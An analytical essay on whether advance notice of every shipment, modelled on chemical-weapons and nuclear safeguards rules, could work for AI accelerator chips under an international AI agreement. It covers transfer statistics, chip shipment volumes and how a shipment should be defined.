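# Can advance notice of every shipment, as used for chemical weapons agents and nuclear material, work for AI chips?

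## What advance notice is, and the argument that it cannot work for AI chips

Advance notice is a message sent to an official body before goods move, listing the shipment's contents, sender, recipient and date. It is not in itself a request for permission. Two arms-control systems rely on it, one for the most dangerous chemicals and one for nuclear material, and some researchers want a similar rule for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Unlike nerve agents and plutonium, those chips sell in the millions and travel as ordinary freight. It is not at all clear that notice of every shipment would work at that scale.

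### Chemicals and nuclear material

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and opens parts of the chemical industry to inspection. Its 193 member states report to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which carried out 200 inspections of industrial sites in 2024 (OPCW, 2025). The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules (OPCW, *Controlled Chemicals*). Schedule 1 covers substances, such as ricin, that have been used as weapons or easily could be, and that have few or no peaceful uses. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with moderate commercial use, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and water-based inks. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses on a large scale, such as phosgene, which has killed soldiers and is also used to make polycarbonate plastics.

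Only Schedule 1 chemicals require advance notice. Under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the sending and receiving states must both notify the OPCW at least 30 days before any transfer, however small. The one exception is for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories need in minute amounts. When 5 milligrams or less is sent for medical or diagnostic purposes, the states can give notice as late as the time of the transfer. This trade is small by design, because the treaty bars each state from holding more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time.

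Nuclear safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that a country has not diverted nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires all its members except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept them. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), a state must notify the agency of any export above one "effective kilogram", normally at least two weeks before the material is prepared for shipping. An effective kilogram is a weighted unit equal to one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium. The state must also report smaller shipments to the same country if they add up to more than the limit within three months, which prevents it from avoiding notification by splitting a large transfer into small ones.

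The nuclear notice is meant to let inspectors measure and seal the material before it leaves. It gives them no power to hold the material back, and the standard safeguards agreement forbids the agency to delay a transfer because of the notice.

### Why an agreement on AI would need to know where chips go

An accelerator is a chip built for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. The usual unit for counting them is the "H100-equivalent", named after Nvidia's H100, a data-center graphics processor (GPU). Governments that agreed to limit AI would want something they could count. Accelerators are easier to count than models because they are expensive physical objects from very few factories, whereas a model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that each dual-use item on the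 nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what went into DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that, according to the draft, was near the state of the art in August 2025. It would also require every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. They chose 16 because, at realistic but optimistic efficiency, 16 H100s would need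 two years to reach the forbidden size, which makes cheating impractical. At the same efficiency, 1,000 H100s would need about twelve days.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a further reason why new chips matter. If every new accelerator goes from the factory into a monitored facility, inspectors have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins; otherwise, they have to keep searching. The search is also hard. The paper cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of those to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15% of the stock.

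Researchers have borrowed from the older treaties since at least *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that takes principles from both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) also draw on nuclear and chemical precedents for what they call a Compute Pause Button. But researchers have mostly carried over inspection and record-keeping. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found a registry of chip locations in seven, tracking of chip production in six and export controls on AI chips in three. Their categories do not include advance notice of shipments.

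The MIRI draft includes a strong form of advance notice. Article V would require at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international. A new international technical body would have to approve the transfer before it proceeds, and inspectors could observe it. For a transfer across a border, both countries would agree on the route, custody and receipt with that body. Another article eases the approval requirement for sales within and between member states, which would be presumed approved, while all other sales would be presumed denied. In their commentary on Article V, Scher and colleagues do not estimate how many transfers this would cover.

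Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" asks for less. Chips would carry unique identifiers, and producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers to a registry. Belfield thinks these companies are fully capable of doing this. Countries without a certified system of AI regulation could not import advanced chips. The proposal emphasizes keeping a reliable record of who has which chips much more than notifying inspectors before a shipment leaves.

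### Four kinds of reporting

The two proposals differ partly because "reporting a transfer" can mean several things. Suppose a server maker in one country sells 1,000 accelerators to a data-center company in another and ships them on 20 May. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price for H100s, the shipment is worth about $31 million.

With advance notice, the receiving body (the office that collects the filings) knows about the shipment before that date. Under MIRI's 14-day rule the notice arrives by 6 May, and under the 30-day chemical rule it would arrive by 20 April. The office learns the sender, the buyer, the quantity and the expected dates, so it can send someone to look and knows when to expect the buyer's confirmation. If the buyer confirms only 900 accelerators, or never confirms at all, an official who compares the two reports can investigate the discrepancy while the carrier still remembers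 the shipment. The cause may be a typing error, a late flight or diversion (delivery to a place or user other than the declared one). However, notice alone does not allow the office to stop the delivery.

A licence is permission to ship, and the accelerators cannot leave until an official grants it. American controls on chip sales to China work this way. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* describes case-by-case approval, with exports capped at 50% of the volume sold to US customers and rules requiring sellers to check who the buyer is. Officials can learn less about a particular delivery from a licence than from an advance notice. If a licence covers 10,000 accelerators over two years, the official who signed it may never hear that 1,000 of them shipped on 20 May.

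A report made after delivery contains much the same details as an advance notice, often more accurately, because plans change and deliveries slip. But it comes too late for anyone to meet the goods on the way. In a letter circulated by the IAEA, one government committed to reporting each import of safeguarded nuclear material above one effective kilogram as soon as possible after receipt. Routine inventory change reports to the agency can be slower, since states have until 30 days after the end of the month to file them. The delivery of 20 May could therefore go unreported until 30 June.

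A periodic total does not list the delivery separately. The office learns only that firms in one country sent, say, 46,000 accelerators to the other between April and June. If the deadline is the 60 days that the IAEA allows for some quarterly declarations, the figure can arrive as late as 29 August, a hundred days after the goods left. If the 1,000 accelerators went to an undeclared building, their new owner could by then have finished several training runs of the size that the MIRI draft forbids.

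Working systems combine these. A state that transfers a Schedule 1 chemical sends its notice, then lists the same transfer, with quantity, recipient and purpose, in a declaration due within 90 days of the end of the year. These chemicals are also subject to licensing requirements. The MIRI draft combines notice with a licence and adds a register of all large chip clusters, updated every 90 days. When the methods are combined, it is easy to blame one for the faults of another. Licensing is slow because an official has to assess the buyer before the goods can ship. A notice involves no such decision, and a company's shipping software could in principle send it. Complaints about how long export licences take are therefore weak evidence against notice, though they do apply to the MIRI draft, which requires both.

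### The objection

Someone can accept that advance notice works for ricin and still think it cannot work for AI chips. The strongest version of that argument has five premises.

1. The movements are too many. The stock already runs to some 20 million chips, which pass from factory to server maker to distributor to data center, and move again for repair or resale. The chemical rule serves a trade in which no country may hold more than a tonne.
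2. Each notice costs too much to file and check. Somebody has to write it and somebody has to read it, and a cross-border delivery produces two filings that an official must then match. If nobody reads the notices, the whole exercise is paperwork.
3. Notices expose trade secrets. They reveal who is buying how many accelerators, and when, before the buyer has announced anything. In the MIRI draft the technical body answers to a council of the United States and China, whose chip companies are rivals.
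4. Known schedules invite theft. A date, a route and a load worth $31 million are just what a hijacker would like to have. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that fences, cameras and jointly monitored gates could protect chips inside data centers, but a truck on a motorway has none of these.
5. Coarser reporting would do the job. Governments could collect quarterly totals, or check the chips where they stand. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine ways to verify that exported chips remain in authorised locations, and judge that such methods could be in place in about a year. An office that knows where the chips are has less need to hear about their journeys.

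The conclusion is that advance notice of every shipment cannot work for AI accelerators, or at any rate is not worth having.

That conclusion does not need all five premises. The number of notices and the cost of each matter together, because a million notices would be manageable if each cost almost nothing, as would a few hundred expensive ones a year. If the total cost is more than governments and companies would ever pay, the scheme fails even if trade secrets and theft are not a problem. Trade secrets could also make it fail, whatever the cost, if companies or governments refused to file notices. So could theft, if notices caused more losses than they prevented. Both of these risks depend heavily on who sees a notice and how early, which the drafters of an agreement can change.

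The claim about coarser reporting is different because, if true, it makes notice unnecessary rather than unworkable. The objector still has to show that notice has some real drawback, since a redundant message is otherwise harmless. A defender of advance notice has to answer all of these objections. Showing that the sums are affordable would not be enough if the notices leaked, or if a quarterly table exposed the same cheats.

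Whether advance notice can work also depends on what counts as "every shipment". Read literally, the MIRI draft would make a university wait 14 days before lending a single accelerator to the university next door, even though it lets groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents stay outside monitored facilities. The nuclear rule applies only above a minimum quantity and bars splitting shipments to stay below it. There would also be fewer shipments to report than chips, because one notice can cover a whole consignment (all the goods that travel together from one sender to one recipient under one set of transport papers), and some current designs put 72 accelerators in a single rack.

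So each premise has to be tested separately, against different evidence. The premise about number can be tested by counting real transfers and consignments, and the one about cost by looking at what offices that already process such filings spend on them. The premises about secrecy and theft can be checked against the rules on who reads a notice. The case for coarser reporting depends on which diversions would be missed by a total or by a check on the chips themselves.

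## How many transfers the chemical and nuclear systems handle

### Schedule 1 chemicals

The strictest existing rule creates very little work. According to the OPCW's report on 2024, 17 states declared 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals for 2023. For 28 of them, both the sending and receiving states gave notice and listed the transfer in their yearly declarations. For the other, only the receiving state did. If each state sent one notice per transfer, the OPCW received 57 notices that year, or about one a week.

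The rate of 28 out of 29 may well be excellent, but the 29 include only transfers that at least one state reported. A shipment would be missing from the count if both governments kept quiet about it, or if neither knew that a laboratory had posted a vial abroad. The one remaining case shows why it is worth asking both the sender and the recipient, since the OPCW learned of that transfer only from the recipient.

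The trade is this small partly because the convention restricts it so tightly. *International export regulations and controls*, a guide from the World Trade Organization (WTO), describes the limits. States may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members of the convention, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The recipient may not pass them on to a third country. So a chemical on this list normally crosses one border, with the knowledge of both governments, and stays in the receiving country.

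The data for 2024 are only partial. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) gives the date on which each state filed each part of its 2024 declaration. At most ten states, including the United States, Russia and Germany, have a date under Schedule 1 transfers. This is not a count of transfers, and some states may report theirs on a different form, so it does not establish that the trade shrank, but it shows no sign of growth either.

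The saxitoxin exception to the 30-day rule came in 1999, two years after the convention took effect. The reason appears to have been public health. Laboratories use the toxin to calibrate tests for paralytic shellfish poisoning, and a month's wait is a problem when a hospital or fishery needs a result immediately. Member states dropped the waiting period for these shipments but still required notice. A rule can therefore shorten the warning period where it gets in the way of ordinary business, while keeping the duty to notify.

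### Schedules 2 and 3

The less dangerous chemicals move in industrial quantities. According to the OPCW, 59 states were involved in transfers of about 9,336 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals in 2023, and 124 states in transfers of about 569,311 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals. States declare these imports and exports once a year instead of announcing each shipment beforehand, and the OPCW compares the importers' declarations with the exporters'.

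For 2023, the comparison covered 1,613 transfers between member states. Of these, 807 involved quantities above the declaration threshold, and 567 of those (70%) showed discrepancies. The discrepancies involved 89 states.

"Transfer" has a different meaning here than it does for Schedule 1. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) explains that each state reports how much of each chemical it imported from and exported to each partner country over the year. Each of the 1,613 transfers therefore appears to be a whole year's trade in one chemical between two countries. The average transfer is about 360 tonnes. If all of the chemicals had travelled in 20-tonne tank containers, the 1,613 transfers would have required about 29,000 loads. Nobody has asked the OPCW to handle a notice for every load, so its experience with these chemicals is no evidence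 about whether it could.

OPCW (2022), in guidance for national officials, describes a discrepancy as a difference between the import and export declarations that exceeds the yearly threshold for the chemical. That threshold is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals and one tonne for most Schedule 2 chemicals, so rounding errors do not explain the 567 discrepancies.

However, these discrepancies can easily have innocent causes. For example, a company might ship 100 tonnes of a solvent ingredient abroad in each of October, November and late December, with the last load arriving in January. The exporting country declares 300 tonnes for the year and the importing country declares 200, so the OPCW finds a discrepancy of 100 tonnes although nothing is missing. Declarations can also differ when the importer buys a mixture under a trade name without realising that it contains a listed chemical, or when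 the goods pass through a trading company in a third country and the two governments name different partners.

Each national figure also depends on answers from many firms. The British authority contacts roughly 350 organisations a year to collect its chemical data, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. If one large importer forgets to answer, the national total is wrong, and so is every comparison that relies on it. Some trade can't be compared at all because only the exporting country has to declare it. For 2023, seven states declared exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to three countries that are outside the convention and so have no duty to declare anything.

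Any search for the cause of a discrepancy starts late. Declarations for 2023 were due at the end of March 2024, more than a year after any delivery made in January 2023. Many states also miss the deadline. Of the 101 states that had declared their activities for 2024 by March 2026, 25 did so late, and Kuwait filed on 30 March 2026, one day before declarations for 2025 were due. Only 72 states met the deadline for 2025. The OPCW can send a query about a discrepancy, and states have a standard form for the reply, but the official who fills it in may be asking a company about a tanker it unloaded two years earlier.

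### Why the two chemical figures are hard to compare

The sender's and receiver's reports match 97% of the time where states give advance notice of transfers, compared with 30% where they only declare yearly totals. A supporter of advance notice for AI chips could cite this difference as evidence for it.

The percentages for Schedule 1 and for Schedules 2 and 3 are hard to compare because they measure different things. For Schedule 1, the OPCW counts whether both states reported the transfer, and it does not say how often they reported the same quantity. If the sender wrote 10 milligrams and the recipient wrote 8, that transfer would presumably still be among the 28. For Schedules 2 and 3, the test is whether the quantities agree, and it applies to the sum of many deliveries, so a single misreported delivery can cause a discrepancy. A state could report every Schedule 3 delivery it received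 and still end the year with one. The small number of Schedule 1 transfers is a lesser problem. If the true rate of agreement were 30%, a result of 28 out of 29 would be almost impossible, so the difference is not just chance.

The people doing the reporting are different too. The world has 28 declarable Schedule 1 facilities, in 24 states, and OPCW inspectors visited 11 of them in 2024. Their staff know the rules and expect the visit. There are also 457 declarable Schedule 2 facilities and 400 declarable Schedule 3 facilities. Of those open to inspection, inspectors visited 18% of the Schedule 2 facilities and 3% of the Schedule 3 facilities. Many of these plants make ordinary commercial products, and their staff have no particular reason to think about chemical weapons. In 108 of the 200 industrial inspections that year, inspectors recommended adding information to the declarations. Three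 times, they arrived at a plant that wasn't inspectable because someone had filled in a declaration incorrectly.

The filing dates in OPCW's 2026 note allow a rough check on how much it matters who reports. The 24 states with Schedule 1 facilities must declare past activities every March and forecast what those facilities will produce at least 90 days before each year begins. Of these states, 21 (88%) filed their declaration for 2024 on time, and 21 filed their forecast for 2026 on time. Belgium and Serbia were late with both. Of the other 77 states that declared their activities for 2024, 55 (71%) were on time.

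The same group of states reported on time about the future as reliably as about the past, and more reliably than other states. Filing on time doesn't show that the reports were accurate, and three late filers out of 24 is limited evidence. But the pattern is what we would expect if much of the Schedule 1 record came from having a few experienced governments do the reporting, and the notice rule contributed less than the raw contrast suggests.

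There is still a decent argument that notice helps. Two governments that must both announce a shipment a month ahead have a reason to talk before it leaves, and they are likely to agree on the chemical, the amount and the date when they do. Each notice covers one shipment, so if the two governments' notices do not match, officials know which shipment to ask about. With yearly totals, they first have to work out which of perhaps twenty deliveries caused the gap. This argument rests on how the procedure works, and the chemical statistics cannot confirm it. A fair test would compare the same firms trading the same chemical with and without notice, but no such test seems to exist.

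### Advance notice of nuclear shipments

Nuclear safeguards also use notices before some movements and reports after them, and it matters a great deal whether a count covers the notices or the reports.

The notice applies only to exports above one effective kilogram, a unit that counts material more heavily the more useful it is for a bomb. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the effective kilograms in uranium enriched to 1% or more equal its weight in kilograms times the square of its enrichment. Each kilogram of power-reactor fuel at 4.5% therefore counts as about 0.002 effective kilograms, so it takes 494 kilograms, roughly one fuel assembly for a common type of reactor, to reach the limit. At 90% enrichment, which is suitable for weapons, 1.23 kilograms is enough.

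The clause against splitting shipments prevents the most obvious way of avoiding this limit. If a state plans to send three 400-gram parcels of plutonium to the same country over ten weeks, each is below the limit, but together they come to 1.2 effective kilograms within three months, so the state must give notice. A state could still send 2.4 kilograms in a year without notice by sending one such parcel every two months, because no three-month period would include more than 800 grams. The rule also does not combine parcels that go to different countries.

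These gaps matter less than they might. At 2.4 kilograms a year, an exporter would need more than three years to send the 8 kilograms that the IAEA uses as its measure for one bomb. All of those shipments would also appear in the ordinary accounting reports, which do not depend on the one-kilogram limit. Advance notice can have a threshold because these reports record the small shipments anyway. A chip agreement that copied the threshold without the accounting reports would lack that record.

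There does not seem to be a published count of how many of these advance notices the IAEA receives. Nuclear shipments are sometimes said to number "in the thousands". That could be right for advance notices, since the limit excludes small exports and the rule does not cover movements inside a country, but it is far too low for all the nuclear transfers that states report.

### Reports after the material has moved

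The best figures on states' reports to the IAEA come from *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016), a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. According to the paper, states reported about 900,000 nuclear material transactions a year, about 500,000 of which concerned domestic or foreign transfers. These figures are now ten years old, and today's total may be quite different.

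Half a million is still far more than 29, but it may not mean that an international office could handle as many advance notices as AI chips would need. These are reports of movements that have already happened, so nobody has to read one before a shipment leaves. One shipment can also produce many transactions, because states report nuclear material in batches, each with its own name and quantity. If a fuel factory exports 30 assemblies in one shipment and records each as a separate batch, the exporter's accounts contain 30 lines and the importer's contain another 30. The same shipment would need only one advance notice, from the exporter. There could therefore be thousands of notices but hundreds of thousands of reported transactions.

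The IAEA then tries to pair every report of a shipment with a report of its receipt, which it calls transit matching. Software automatically pairs about 95% of domestic transfers but only about 25% of foreign ones, and IAEA staff handle the rest by hand. Gilligan and colleagues do not say how many of the 500,000 are foreign. If 1% were, the software would leave about 28,500 unpaired. If 10% were, it would leave about 60,000.

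The 75% of foreign nuclear transfers that the software cannot pair is not comparable to the 70% of chemical transfers that show discrepancies. The chemical figure comes from comparing two national totals. The nuclear figure comes from a computer program's first pass. An unpaired report does not mean that plutonium is missing, and a person can presumably settle many of these cases by looking at both reports.

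Still, the gap between 95% and 25% is striking, given that the material and the task are the same. Within one country, a single authority collects the sender's and recipient's reports. It can require both to use the same codes for describing material and compare their reports before passing them on. When a shipment crosses a border, each country's authority writes its own report, often with different software and practices, and the IAEA may be the first office to see both.

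The problems that arise then are often mundane. A factory ships a batch and records its weight as 1,000.2 kilograms. The recipient weighs it at 999.8 kilograms on a different scale, renames the batch to suit its own filing system, and reports the new weight and name. Both parties reported honestly, but a program that looks for identical entries won't match their reports. Gilligan and colleagues therefore say that recipients must first report the values the shipper declared, preferably under the shipper's batch name, and submit any correction afterwards. The recipient initially reports a weight it has found to be slightly wrong, but this lets the software pair the two reports, and an inspector can then examine the correction as a separate entry.

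Another cause is political. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states report many of their transfers voluntarily, with a lot of discretion. A shipper may report a transfer that the recipient chooses not to report, or a report may leave out details that the software needs. Better clerical work would not fix this. An agreement on AI chips could avoid this problem by making reports compulsory for everyone, including the United States and China, though it is unclear whether both would accept that duty.

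These findings come from a meeting that Oak Ridge held in February 2016 with ten invited representatives from the United States, Japan, Canada, the IAEA and Euratom (the European Union's nuclear inspectorate). The organisers gave them test cases about an imaginary country, Neptune. In one, Neptune reports an export, and the IAEA replies that the code for the foreign recipient belongs to a facility that has been shut down. In another, Neptune reports an export and learns two weeks later that the ship had mechanical trouble and returned without delivering anything. A notice system for chips would also need a way to correct the record when a reported shipment is not delivered.

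The participants thought that inaccurate reports were a bigger problem than late ones. But lateness also causes problems, because an unmatched transfer becomes harder to resolve as the people who handled it move on and the records get lost. The IAEA sends states lists of their unmatched imports every quarter and a wider statement twice a year, yet some entries stay open for years and a few for decades. Gilligan and colleagues suggest putting pressure on slower governments by publishing the number of unmatched transfers by country in the agency's annual safeguards report.

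They also suggest that countries which trade a lot of nuclear material should sign bilateral agreements to notify each other before a shipment and promptly confirm its receipt. The two national authorities would exchange these notices directly, so that they could agree on the figures before either reported to the IAEA. The nuclear literature offers little stronger support than this for the idea that advance notice makes records more accurate. It is the judgement of a small group of practitioners, and nobody at the meeting had measured the effect. But their careers are spent trying to match these reports, and they thought an extra message before shipment would save more trouble than it caused.

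## What counts as one shipment of AI hardware

AI chips could require anywhere from a few thousand notices a year to many times the IAEA's half a million transfer reports, depending on whether each notice covers everything on a truck, one rack, one server or one chip.

### How many accelerators ship in a year

Epoch AI estimates quarterly sales of each major accelerator, mostly from company accounts and analysts' reports. Its figures for the first three quarters of 2025 add up to about 7.7 million accelerators, a rate of just over 10 million a year. The figures cover Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which supply most of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the individual estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

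A reasonable round figure for the number of AI chips shipped in 2026 is 12 million. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics, expected to triple next year?* (2025) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast of 70,000 to 80,000 of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, which would hold 5.0 to 5.8 million GPUs. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's own accelerators (TPUs) in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. If those two quarters are typical, the year's total is about 2.6 million. Amazon, AMD and Huawei would add 3.6 million if they kept to their pace of late 2025. These figures add up to 11 to 12 million, before counting the GPUs that Nvidia sells outside its 72-GPU racks.

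This estimate may be too low. NVIDIA reported that its data-center revenue rose 110% on the year to $107.6 billion in its latest quarter. Revenue is a poor guide to the number of boxes shipped when prices are rising, though, and TrendForce's *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates* (2026) forecasts that the newest racks will cost about twice as much as the previous ones. TrendForce also projected that Google's demand for TPUs would grow nearly 80% in 2026, which would bring the world total closer to 14 million accelerators.

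Epoch AI's data show that AI chip sales rose by about 20% between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, from 2.25 to 2.70 million, while the computing power sold nearly tripled. The workload of an office that counts chips would therefore grow much more slowly than the computing power sold.

Even "one chip" needs a definition. Sun (2025) reported in October that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell-generation GPUs. Epoch AI explains that Huang was counting dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside a GPU. Each Blackwell GPU has two, so the company had shipped 3 million GPUs. If a seller counted dies and the buyer counted GPUs, they would report 144 and 72 for the same rack, and an official would have to investigate a discrepancy even though nothing was missing. The sensible unit is the finished package, with its dies and memory joined together,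 because that is the smallest thing anyone can install and use.

### Servers, racks and consignments

Most accelerators reach their users inside larger machines. H100s commonly came in servers of eight. The 72-GPU rack is by far the most popular form of Blackwell, according to Epoch AI. The new Vera Rubin generation also uses a 72-GPU rack, which EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks* (2026) describes as a liquid-cooled system with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

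The table shows how many notices a year's sales would require if every accelerator were shipped the same way and only the final delivery needed a notice.

| One notice for each | Accelerators covered | Notices at 10 million a year | Notices at 12 million a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accelerator | 1 | 10,000,000 | 12,000,000 |
| Server | 8 | 1,250,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Rack | 72 | 139,000 | 167,000 |
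| Consignment of 50 racks | 3,600 | 2,800 | 3,300 |

The choice of unit changes the shipment count by a factor of 3,600, so it hardly matters whether the true number of accelerators is 10 million or 14 million.

The figure of 50 racks per consignment is a guess, and probably too high. Quartz quotes Huang as saying that Nvidia's large servers weigh "nearly two tons" each. If a full rack weighs that much, 50 weigh about 100 tons, or roughly five truckloads. If each truck carried ten racks under its own papers, 12 million accelerators would make about 16,700 consignments instead of 3,300, which is still a small number.

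Small orders affect the number of notices far more. Suppose that 90% of the 12 million accelerators travel in consignments of 50 racks and the other 10% travel as single eight-chip servers, each to a different buyer. The bulk deliveries would need 3,000 notices and the single servers 150,000, so 98% of the notices would cover 10% of the chips. If single servers made up 1% of the chips instead, they would need 15,000 notices. The number of notices depends mostly on this share, but no published figure establishes whether it is closer to 10% or 1%.

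Nvidia's sales appear to be spreading beyond the largest buyers. TrendForce expects the five largest North American cloud companies to buy about 60% of Nvidia's racks in 2026, down from about 70% in 2025. Combined with Morgan Stanley's forecasts, those shares imply that all other buyers will get about 30,000 racks in 2026, up from about 8,000 in 2025. Some of these buyers, such as Tesla and the cloud company CoreWeave, are also very large and presumably take delivery in bulk. Resale adds smaller shipments. In 2024, Semafor described more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they said were Nvidia products in China, some of them selling eight-chip servers for around $300,000.

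A minimum size would exempt many small shipments, but only if the drafters choose it carefully. The MIRI draft sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored chips. If the same limit applied to notices, a server with eight H100s would be exempt, but one with eight of Nvidia's B200s, the Blackwell GPU that went on sale in late 2024, would count as about 20 H100-equivalents and need a notice. As chips improve, it takes fewer of them to reach a fixed limit on computing power, so a limit of 16 would exempt few of the 150,000 servers in the example.

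A limit of one rack would exempt them all. But a rack of 72 B200s has about as much computing power as 180 H100s, enough to finish, in about two months, the training run that the MIRI draft forbids. A buyer could also stay below the limit by ordering one server at a time, unless the rule added up shipments to the same recipient, as the nuclear rule does for shipments to the same country.

The rack is not a fixed unit either. According to Jon Peddie Research, Nvidia's next rack design, called Kyber, holds 144 GPUs and is due in 2027. If a treaty required one notice per rack, the same number of GPUs would need half as many notices as with the current design. A better rule would define a shipment by the journey and require the notice to state how many accelerators are on board.

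### From chip factory to data center

An accelerator is shipped several times before anyone trains a model on it. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers. It then joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a step called advanced packaging, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes. Another plant mounts the packages on circuit boards. A server maker such as Foxconn or Dell builds the boards into servers or racks, and a carrier delivers these to the data center.

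Suppose TSMC packages a GPU in Taiwan using memory from South Korea, a nearby plant mounts it on a board, a factory in Mexico builds the rack, and the buyer's data center is in Texas. The memory crosses one border before the accelerator exists. The finished accelerator then makes three journeys and crosses two borders, from Taiwan to Mexico and from Mexico to the United States. It also changes owner three times if TSMC sells it to Nvidia, Nvidia sells it to the server maker, and the server maker sells the rack to a cloud company.

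Other chips change hands differently. Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, which orders them from TSMC and sells them to Google, so a TPU may change owners only twice even if it travels just as far. A cloud company might buy GPUs directly from Nvidia and pay a contractor to assemble them, so the contractor never owns them. A rule requiring notice of each sale would therefore produce different numbers of notices for nearly identical journeys.

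Border crossings are also an unreliable trigger for notice. DIGITIMES, in *鴻海搶頭香 德州廠2027年初量產NVIDIA Vera Rubin模組化AI貨櫃* (2026), reports that Foxconn's Texas plant will start mass-producing AI systems in early 2027. If that plant replaced the Mexican factory in the example, the GPU would enter the United States on a circuit board, and the finished rack would travel only within the country. This could become common, since Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. A rule that covered only international shipments would then often miss the most important trip, the delivery of a working machine to its user. The MIRI draft avoids this gap because it also covers domestic transfers.

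The duty to give notice should begin after the wafer stage but before final delivery. A bare die without memory or packaging can't run anything, and some dies will fail their tests. The user becomes known at final delivery, but if the duty began only then, accelerators could disappear from a warehouse between the packaging plant and the rack factory without appearing in a notice.

The first notice should probably be required when an accelerator leaves the packaging plant, because very few plants do this work and the finished accelerator first exists there. Each later journey to another site would need its own notice until the accelerator reaches a data center. If a rack factory had received 7,200 accelerators and shipped 99 full racks, which contain 7,128, an official could ask where the other 72 were. They might be awaiting assembly or faulty.

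The extra notices would add little work. If each accelerator makes three journeys, in consignments of 3,600, there would be about 10,000 consignments a year. The earlier journeys might need fewer consignments than this assumes, because loose packages and boards take up much less space than racks.

### Hard cases

These considerations suggest a working definition. A shipment is the physical movement of one or more finished accelerators from one site to another, on one journey and for one recipient, whoever owns them. Several ordinary business practices could be hard to classify under this definition.

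Under the working definition, a move between two sites of one company counts as a shipment, so the company has to give notice. For example, if a cloud company trucks 20 racks from Virginia to Ohio, there is no sale, no customs form and possibly no invoice. A rule based on sales would miss these racks, which hold about 3,600 H100-equivalents.

Portable data centers raise a related problem. The Foxconn systems that DIGITIMES describes are modular containers, which a company could load onto a truck with the accelerators still installed. The rule therefore has to cover hardware already in use as well as new hardware in boxes.

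Suppose 400 accelerators leave Taiwan for a distributor in Singapore, who sells them to a Malaysian company while they are in the air. If the plane still lands in Singapore, the original notice is correct, and the onward trip to Malaysia is a second shipment. But if the carrier goes straight to Malaysia, the notice lists the wrong country and recipient, and it is too late to give 14 days' notice of the new delivery.

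If the rule let sellers correct a notice after departure, a smuggler could name a respectable data center and substitute the real buyer later. A safer rule would require the goods to complete the journey in the notice and stay at that destination until the distributor has given notice of the next journey. Honest traders would lose some time when a destination changed along the way, but this should be rare for machines that cost several million dollars each and need a prepared building.

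When an accelerator fails, it may go back to its maker while a replacement with a different serial number comes from another warehouse. Under the definition, these are two shipments. If 2% of the world's 20 million accelerators needed replacing each year, and every failed unit and every replacement travelled alone, there would be about 800,000 repair shipments a year, far more than all the bulk deliveries of new accelerators. Waiting 14 days for each replacement would also leave expensive servers idle.

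Grouping repairs would greatly reduce the number of shipments. If 500 data centers each sent back one box of failed parts and received one box of replacements a week, they would account for 52,000 shipments a year. The rule could also shorten the notice period for repairs, as the chemical rule does for small medical samples of saxitoxin. It should still require the serial numbers of both the failed part and its replacement, because a dishonest owner could report a working accelerator as broken and send it elsewhere.

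**A spare-parts pool.** To avoid such delays, a server maker might keep 200 accelerators in a warehouse beside a large data center. The simplest solution is to require notice when the maker stocks the warehouse, and to treat the warehouse as part of the data center. Technicians could then fetch a spare at any time, and inspectors could count those that remain. The MIRI draft would already require monitoring for a pool of 200 H100s. However, treating the warehouse as part of the data center works only if it serves a single site. If it served five data centers across a region, each delivery would again count as a shipment.

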